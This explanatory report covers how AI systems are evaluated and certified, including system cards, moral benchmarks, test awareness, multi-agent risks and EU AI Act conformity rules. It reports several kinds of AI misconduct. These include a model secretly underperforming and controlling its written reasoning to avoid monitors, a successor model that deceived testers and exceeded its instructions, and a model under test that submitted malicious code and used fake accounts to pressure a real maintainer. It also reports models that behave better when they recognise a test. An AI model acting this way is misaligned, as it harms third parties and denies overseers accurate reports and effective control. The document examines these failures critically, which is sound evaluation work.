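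A model that withstands most attacks on average can still fail against someone who keeps trying. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of these attacks, compared with 96.23 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell to about one eighteenth of what it was. But if attacks succeed independently at the new rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 19 percent chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 1,000 has an 88 percent chance. These percentages aren't forecasts, because developers can block persistent attackers. For one set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI used a stricter measure that counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

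Some error rates overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI built its tests of harmful requests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. These tests are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but a 10 percent error rate on them wouldn't mean that 10 percent of ordinary conversations go wrong. An assessor who used that figure in a risk calculation would greatly overestimate the harm.

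OpenAI also published unfavourable results. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to underperform in secret, it could do so without detection. OpenAI had seen no evidence that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and concluded that the risk of evasion might largely be limited to tasks needing little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, accepts most of the card's main claims but considers those about hidden messages unjustified. This objection has merit, because failing to find hidden messages is weaker evidence of their absence if the model is good at hiding them.

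A card can also change after publication. Within three weeks, OpenAI had corrected the model's health scores because a test had been misconfigured, and had added a warning that finding no failures in the alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI was right to correct the record, but anyone who quotes a card should give the date of the version they read.

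### How results affect release

Developers also publish frameworks that set out in advance how test results should affect their decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company doesn't release it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of these people belong to the company, and the word "sufficiently" leaves them a lot of discretion.

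OpenAI has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates its practices to rules in California and the EU. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could in principle pose a catastrophic risk under one but not the other.

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating led to a delay and stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released the model. OpenAI paused part of its work on the model in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and released it in September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely. OpenAI also added monitoring of the model's tool use and reserved the most powerful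 cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes the deception as a failure to report accurately what the model had done.

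OpenAI's rejection of GPT-6 Astra's successor is good evidence that tests can stop a commercially important release. It also shows that a result for one version proves little about the next. In one test, models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could go beyond their authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Within a month, the company rejected GPT-6 Astra's successor, partly for exceeding its instructions.

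OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may well have fixed the problem, but repeated attempts also make it easier for an unsafe version to pass by luck. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 10 percent of the time. If a developer makes five unsafe versions and tests each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. According to the commentary on GPT-6 Astra's card, developers could do most of the training for a version like GPT-6.1 within a week, so repeated attempts may take fairly little effort. A developer can reduce the risk of a lucky pass by holding back some tests until the final decision and reporting how many versions failed.

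A decision about release also comes too late for some risks, because a company's own staff may already be using the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. It describes full safety cases, of the kind used for aircraft, as an aspiration, since each more capable model may behave in unexpected ways.

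### Tests of moral judgement

Most tests in a system card concern particular kinds of bad behaviour, but researchers have also tried to test moral judgement in general. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced an early benchmark, ETHICS, with more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In one pair, a cleaner claims to deserve wages for keeping the boss's house clean, then claims to deserve a new car for the same work. The model should label the first claim reasonable and the second unreasonable.

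A year later, researchers in Seattle released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary people. It agreed with human judges in about 92 percent of its tests. After it went online, users soon found that it would approve of terrible acts if they added a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy". The high score reflected the kinds of questions in the test, but users were free to ask other kinds.

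Newer tests examine the reasoning as well as the verdict. MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria written by experts. The criteria describe what a good answer should consider or avoid. An invented item in this style might involve a woman who wants help telling her brother, who has just lost his job, that she won't contribute to their father's care:

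| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Considers what the father needs | +3 |
| Notices that the brother may be unable to pay | +2 |
| Recognises that the woman may not be able to afford it either | +2 |
| Suggests a practical next step | +1 |
| Calls her selfish without knowing her circumstances | −2 |

Two answers can both score 4 out of 8 but differ in ways that only the results for each criterion show. One considers the father and the brother and suggests a family meeting, but calls the woman selfish. The other considers the father and suggests the meeting, but never mentions the brother.

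*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model might give a good answer only because its training data contained a similar one. Haas and colleagues therefore propose testing models on unfamiliar cases that superficially resemble familiar ones. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A model that objected on grounds of incest would be responding to a superficial resemblance.

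Evaluators can also change one detail at a time. The answer should change if the son had not agreed to the donation, but not if the question merely used different names. Older models often changed their answers when only the wording changed. Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, about family and got different answers depending on whether the question contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant". When a small change in wording reverses the answer, it's hard to say that the test has measured the model's view.

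### Is there a right answer?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark needs correct answers, but philosophers disagree about which moral theory is right and whether moral facts exist. Surveying the public doesn't solve this, because a survey shows only what people believe, and the majority may be wrong. Philosophers designed dilemmas such as the runaway trolley, where someone must choose who dies, to explore intuitions and compare theories, so a benchmark that treats one choice as correct misuses them. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that developers should talk about values instead and state whose values they mean.

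Some moral questions seem to have answers that almost nobody disputes. For example, a model should not help a stalker find a victim, whichever moral theory is true. This justifies tests that look for clear failures. However, if test designers remove every disputed question, only easy ones remain, so a high score is little evidence of how the model would handle a harder case, such as a family argument over care.

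Tests of reasoning don't require evaluators to choose a correct verdict, since people who disagree about what the woman should do may agree that her father's needs matter. But someone still has to choose the criteria and how many points each is worth. A person who thinks children have a strict duty to support their parents might object to awarding any points for considering whether she can afford it.

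A third approach is to test models without claiming to measure moral truth. An evaluator can measure whether a model follows a published code, as in ethics-based auditing, or describe the range of values in its answers, as Johnson does. Haas and colleagues likewise want tests to allow for reasonable moral disagreement between communities. These tests have clearer standards, though a model could follow a bad code perfectly. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument therefore holds against a single score for ethicality, but it does not rule out narrower tests whose designers say what they are measuring.

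### When judgement and conduct differ

Even a perfect moral benchmark would only show what a model says about a case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, on cybersecurity tasks. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says nobody was harmed.

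The institute then reran the scenario, as it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which is evidence against the explanation that it had mistaken the project for part of the exercise. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

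A benchmark of the separate questions would have given the model credit for judgement that didn't guide its actions. It isn't clear why its actions didn't match its judgement. The direct question was only about right and wrong, whereas in the exercise the model also had a task to complete. It may also have treated the target as unreal, even though the testers had said it was real.

The incident is limited evidence about ordinary customers' use of the model, because they would have had the safeguards that were missing here. The missing safeguards matter less for comparing the model's words with its actions. To learn how an agent will behave, an evaluator has to give it a task, preferably on a copy of the internet rather than the real one. This test put the software's maintainer at risk without their agreement, even though the people running it were responsible for reducing such risks.

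### Models that recognise a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the reruns, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may therefore come from better behavior or from a better ability to detect tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for random guessing. Models have advanced a lot since then.

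Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of situations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the evaluator will observe misconduct in

5% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5% of tests,

a tenth of the rate to expect in use.

A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. When a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean trials, that limit is 0.3 percent. But if the model recognised 900 of them as tests, only the other 100 are informative about real use, and the limit rises to 3 percent. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit slowly, because only one in ten would be informative.

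A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily pretending, since it might have behaved well anyway. Evaluators can compare its conduct in tests where it mentions being tested with its conduct in the others. This comparison is imperfect because the tests it recognises may also be the least realistic or the most obviously dangerous. It also misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. OpenAI revised its card to clarify that it measures such thoughts only when they appear in the written reasoning. If a model controls its reasoning better, recorded suspicion could fall just because the model writes less of it down.

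More realistic tests are a partial solution. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks based on its staff's real work, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are probably harder for models to recognise as tests than artificial dilemmas are. However, if the flags relied partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop may only mean that GPT-6 Astra's misconduct was harder to detect.

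### How good the benchmarks are

Even good tests can be hard to interpret in these ways, and many benchmarks have more basic faults. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts assessed construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. They found that many benchmarks relied on vague or disputed definitions of qualities such as safety and reasoning, and that only 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models.

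A ranking reported without statistics may reflect little more than chance. If one model gets 82 percent of 500 questions right and another gets 80 percent of a similar set, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points. A newspaper might report that the first model is more ethical, even though a different set of questions could have reversed the order. The sampled benchmarks came from leading conferences, so benchmarks that companies develop for their own use could be better or worse.

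Other effects go largely unreported. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues analysed 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 evaluations from after release, and interviewed developers, for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they couldn't fill all the gaps, because only the developer knows exactly where its data came from, what the training cost and who moderated the content. Developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

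A developer that hasn't published a test result may still have run the test and kept the result private. This makes little practical difference to an outsider deciding whether to use the model.

### The model and the product

Many evaluators test a model through a developer interface, which lets software send it thousands of questions. The public uses an app or website, where the company may have added instructions, web searches, filters or links to official information. Results from the developer interface may therefore not apply to the app or website, and vice versa.

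NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US elections of November 2026, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the website.

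Anthropic's objection is sound in principle, but the nonprofit's answer weakens it in this case. Someone could settle the matter by asking both versions the same questions on the same day, several times each, and having people mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. The results for both versions would be useful, because other companies build products on the developer interface and their customers may also ask where to vote.

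The distinction also matters for system cards. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without the product's additional safeguards, but tested responses to users under 18 with age protections in place. The first tests show how the model behaves if the additional safeguards fail, while the second are closer to what a teenager will experience, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### Groups of agents

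Organisations increasingly give work to several agents at once. Testing each agent and finding it acceptable doesn't show that the group will be.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. They attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on.

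If agents check for a problem less often because another agent might do it, this can outweigh the advantage of having more agents. Suppose an agent working alone always checks for a certain problem and notices it 90 percent of the time, so it misses 10 percent. If three agents always checked independently, they would all miss it only 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, of the time. But if each one checks only 40 percent of the time, its chance of noticing the problem falls to 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent. All three then miss it 0.64³, or about 26 percent, of the time, which is worse than one agent alone.

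Letting the agents chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably help. Appointing one agent as safety lead did help, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Both change how the team is organised, so an evaluator who looked only at the models would miss their effect.

Agents that work for different people can also cause harm even when none of them neglects anything. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. For example, ten farms might share a well that can supply 100 units of water a day. If each farm's agent takes 12 units, a reasonable amount for its own crops, the total is 120 and the well gradually runs dry. A single agent for all ten could give each farm 10 units.

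Each of the ten agents would pass if tested separately, because it followed its owner's instructions and took a modest amount of water. The problem is their combined effect, which no single developer or farmer is responsible for testing. The farmers could share a single agent, but they would then have to trust whoever controls it to divide the water fairly.

Developers have begun to test some interactions between agents. OpenAI, for example, tested whether GPT-6 Astra would respond to messages from outside agents when it wasn't supposed to. Testing every combination is impractical, because even 20 different agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Evaluators could instead test the arrangements an organisation plans to use, and repeat the tests when it adds an agent or changes who is in charge.

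## What do laws, standards and certificates attest?

Few buyers can run the tests described above, so many look for a certificate or mark instead. How much they can learn from it depends mainly on which requirements it covers and who checked compliance.

The most important schemes are the EU's AI Act, which is law, and ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for organisations that make or use AI. A "notified body" in the table is an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products under EU law.

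| | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Who assesses | Evidence | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, self-assessment | One AI system, and how its provider manages quality | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The provider | Its own documents and test results | Until a substantial modification |
| AI Act, outside assessment | The same | The same | A notified body | The provider's documents and data, and extra tests if needed | At most four or five years, or until a substantial modification |
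| EU code for general-purpose models | How a provider manages its models' risks | The code's commitments | The provider, under the European Commission's supervision | Its own documents and evaluations | No certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The standard and the organisation's own AI policy | A certification company | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | Usually three years, with yearly checks |

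### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Its examples of high-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems don't need a conformity assessment, so not having one doesn't indicate a problem.

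A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use falls in an area listed in the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox gives these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic practices. A provider may decide for itself that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, but it must then document its reasons and register the system. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

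The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, and reduce them until it judges the residual risk acceptable;
- use data of suitable quality and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- tell deployers what the system can and can't do;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

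It also needs a quality management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records by which it makes sure that all this happens.

The Act's requirements depend heavily on how the words "acceptable", "suitable" and "appropriate" are interpreted. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a CV-sorting program must be, or which fairness measure should be equal between men and women. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since no single figure could suit both exam marking and border control, but it allows two providers to claim compliance at very different levels of quality.

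The list also includes little about effects on people. A provider must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the AI Act doesn't require it to run a trial like the one in Copenhagen or to show that the system does enough good to justify its use. The fundamental rights impact assessment is a separate duty of certain deployers.

### When a provider may assess itself

For every listed area except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without any outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Under the procedure described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

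Under the EU AI Act, a company can declare its own CV-sorting software compliant, whereas New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools. A program like Smart Check would very likely be high-risk too, because it helps a public authority decide on benefits. Amsterdam built Smart Check, so the city would be the provider and could assess the program itself. The city's records and bias tests might well have satisfied the Act just before the pilot in which the program failed.

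Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd, face stricter rules. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

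AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, clarifies that adding AI doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose self-assessment, provided it has also applied standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

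A face recognition system may need an outside check while a program that affects who gets a job or a benefit does not, probably because there may not be enough qualified assessors for everything on the list. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

### What a notified body sees

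Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the outside assessor, called a notified body, does more than review the provider's documents. It can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them, and it can demand more evidence. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can examine the model itself only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. If the training data fall short, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again.

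This process might have caught the flaw in the American healthcare program that predicted patients' costs when hospitals wanted to know their needs, depending on the examiner. The documents would have shown that the program forecast costs accurately. But the Act also requires providers to state what their data are supposed to measure, which would give a good examiner a reason to ask whether cost was the right target. A less curious examiner could accept the statement as complete without asking that question.

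If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products, and the body can renew it after another assessment. In the meantime, the body audits the provider periodically, and the provider has to report changes that could affect compliance.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whoever did the first one. Systems that keep learning after release are a partial exception, because changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. A hiring program that relearns from each year's recruits could therefore start ranking applicants differently without a new assessment, if its provider had described that kind of change in advance.

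### What the CE mark means

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software. The mark is the provider's own statement that the product meets the applicable EU requirements. No public authority awards it. If a notified body was involved, its four-digit number appears next to the mark, so buyers can see whether anyone outside the company took part in the assessment.

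The statement still has some value, because authorities can investigate the product later and the provider can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

A CE mark can also refer to laws other than the AI Act. A hospital scanner with AI that went on sale in 2026 carries one because of the rules on medical devices. The mark doesn't yet show compliance with the AI Act, whose high-risk requirements don't apply to such products until 2028.

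### Later dates and older systems

The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

If the first unit of a type of system went on sale before those dates, systems of that type are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells one copy of an exam-marking program in November 2027 can therefore go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't changed.

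This spares companies from reassessing all their old products at once. But it also gives them a reason not to change a design, even when the change might correct a bias.

Another amendment should make bias easier to find. Testers need to know people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. Providers of high-risk systems could already use it, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

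Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the EU has only postponed the problem. The delay is fairly good evidence that the original timetable was unrealistic, but it doesn't show that the requirements are excessive. A company can't easily judge how hard it is to comply until someone has set out in detail what compliance involves.

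### The first harmonised standard

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are supposed to supply that detail. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk AI. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The only standard with legal effect so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it became a harmonised standard in October, when the Official Journal cited it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates its legal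 effect to 14 October.

A provider that follows EN 18286 benefits from a presumption that its quality management is adequate, but this presumption doesn't cover its system's accuracy or fairness. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything". Good procedures make it more likely that somebody will notice a bad model, but they don't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

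If neither standards nor substitute specifications are ready by December 2027, every provider of a biometric system will need an outside body to assess the system. Providers of systems for the other listed uses will still assess themselves, but with less guidance.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The models themselves get no conformity assessment or CE mark, although a high-risk system built on one would need both.

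Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, analyses what the code requires inside a company. The provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could stop people at the company from each assuming that someone else is dealing with a problem. However, the provider sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

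The Commission describes the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but following it doesn't create the same legal presumption. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models as of October 2026. A developer that says it follows the code is therefore mostly describing how it manages risk. A customer who wants to know how the model behaves still has to read the test results.

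### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, also concerns management, and any organisation that makes or uses AI can apply for a certificate. The organisation writes an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses the risks and impacts of its systems, and decides how to deal with them. It then compares its measures with the 38 controls listed in the standard and justifies any it leaves out. The certifier checks whether the organisation has done all this and whether staff follow the procedures.

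The certificate doesn't attest that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. Suppose one bank's policy is to accept loan software only if its error rates for men and women differ by less than 10 percentage points, and another's limit is 2 points. Both banks could be certified, because each has a policy and follows it. A certificate may also cover only one department or product line, so a customer should read the scope printed on it.

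Auditors usually examine a sample of the records. If a company has 40 AI systems and has never assessed the impact of three of them, an auditor who picks four systems at random will miss all three with a probability of

(37 × 36 × 35 × 34)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 72%.

The certifier normally returns each year for a shorter check. If auditors draw a fresh sample of four at the first audit and at each of two later ones, the chance of missing all three systems every time is 0.72³, or about 38 percent. Auditors reduce this chance by choosing the riskiest systems first, but they depend on the company's own list to know which systems exist.

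ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to assess an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society. An organisation following it describes the system, its data and where it will operate, identifies who is affected, and considers benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. The standard contains guidance but no requirements, so organisations can't be certified against it, and a company that claims to follow it may have followed only part of it. A customer would still learn more about a particular system from a good impact assessment than from a management certificate.

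ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the companies that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can use it to check the certifiers. This makes it harder to sell a certificate after a quick look at a few documents, but the certificate still attests to an organization's system for managing AI.

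An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. EN 18286 covers similar topics but is based on the Act's legal duties, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves an organisation more freedom to set its own objectives.

### Certificates with "ethical" in the name

Some schemes promise more, such as the certification programme that the engineering association IEEE markets as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd*, the programme's ethical framework covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE certifies professionals as well as products, and a certified professional can work on an uncertified product.

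These four criteria correspond roughly to four of the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The other three (human oversight, technical robustness and safety, and the well-being of society and the environment) have no separate criterion, though an assessor might raise some of them under accountability.

A more basic gap is that the four criteria don't cover the system's purpose. An app might learn when each user is most likely to gamble and send an offer at that moment. Its maker could explain clearly how it works, take responsibility for complaints, treat men and women alike and keep everyone's data secure. The app would do well on all four criteria, but many people would still think nobody should build it.

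IEEE's four defined criteria are a reasonable place for a certifier to start, because they are easier to check than a vague standard of overall goodness. But they don't justify the name, because most people who see a mark of "ethical AI" will assume that someone has considered whether the product ought to exist.

The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), which checks publishers' audience figures, offers a certificate to media companies. *AAM's Ethical AI Certification* describes it as helping them to prioritise transparency, accountability and "ethical best practices" when they introduce AI, so the certificate is mainly about the company's conduct. A newspaper could tell readers which articles were written with AI and name an editor responsible for each one, even if its articles contained more mistakes than before and it had dismissed half its reporters.

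In October 2026 the British auditing organisation ABC joined the scheme. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* says the partnership will give consumers, advertisers and regulators greater confidence in how media companies use AI. Whether that confidence is justified depends on what the auditors check and how often companies fail. Readers could reasonably ask ABC for this information, and anyone offered a product with the IEEE mark could ask for the assessor's report and the product version it covers.

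### Who should make the value judgements?

The case for standards is that laws like the AI Act are too general for anyone to check compliance without them. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that EN 18286 translates legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. Standards also make products easier to compare. If one company tests its software on 50 patients and another on 50,000, both may call their products "appropriately accurate", but a standard could require a minimum number of patients and a common way of reporting the results.

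Critics object that a standard for AI also has to settle moral questions. Engineers who write a standard on discrimination have to take a position on justice, which they don't have to do when they set the width of a plug. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies.

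Suppose a standard allows a fairness measure to differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points. The first version of Smart Check would pass or fail depending on the measure:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | 3.98 points | Pass |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% | 18.02 points | Fail |
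| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% | 6.27 points | Fail |

The choice of measure in the standard determines whether the program passes. That choice is a moral one, as is the choice of a 5-point limit. The committee could avoid both by requiring providers only to select a measure and explain their choice. That would leave the decision to the company that wants to sell the software, and meeting the standard would then show little more than that the company had written an explanation.

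The membership of the committees therefore matters. Consumers have had some say, since the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. People outside the committees find it harder to follow the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. More transparency would let people see who argued for a 5-point limit, but it wouldn't let them vote on it.

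The other common complaint is that standards reward paperwork, which is partly right, especially about self-assessment, where the provider mostly compares its own documents with the law. A company with a large legal department can document a mediocre product very well, while a small company may struggle to document a better one. The EU has responded by letting smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. But investigators also need documents when something goes wrong. If Rotterdam had been required to keep a record of its bias tests, an auditor could have noticed years earlier that the city had never run its test script.

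It would be sensible for elected bodies to decide which inequalities are unacceptable in a field such as welfare, and for technical committees to specify how to measure them. Legislators would then have to discuss false positive rates, which few may want to do, and would need to hear about the software earlier than Amsterdam's councillors did.

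## Who carries out evaluations, and can they be relied on?

A standard is only useful if somebody competent and honest checks whether a system meets it. The developer's own staff usually know the system best, but an unwelcome finding may delay their employer's product. Outsiders are freer to criticise but often see much less of the system. New York City tried to address this by requiring independent audits of hiring software, and researchers studying the results have shown where such a law can fail.

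### Insiders and outsiders

| Evaluator | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Usually the fullest | Strong on the software, often weaker on its effects | Low | Can fix or delay a product if managers agree |
| Paid consultant | Whatever the client allows | Varies | Limited, because the client may not come back | Can advise |
| Independent auditor | Depends on the law or contract | Varies, because the profession is new | Higher, unless the company under audit pays | Can withhold approval |
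| Regulator | Can often demand documents | Often short of technical staff | High, apart from political pressure | Can impose penalties |
| Academic researcher | Often only the public product | Strong within a specialism | High, unless the company supplies money or data | Can publish |
| Journalist | Public records, leaks and negotiated access | Good at finding the people affected | High | Can create public pressure |

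These are typical cases, and much depends on the particular arrangement. The journalists who tested Smart Check remotely could calculate its error rates on real applicants, which a consultant can do only if the client agrees.

Internal teams may not be able to use their access well, even when it is the best available. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI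 replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

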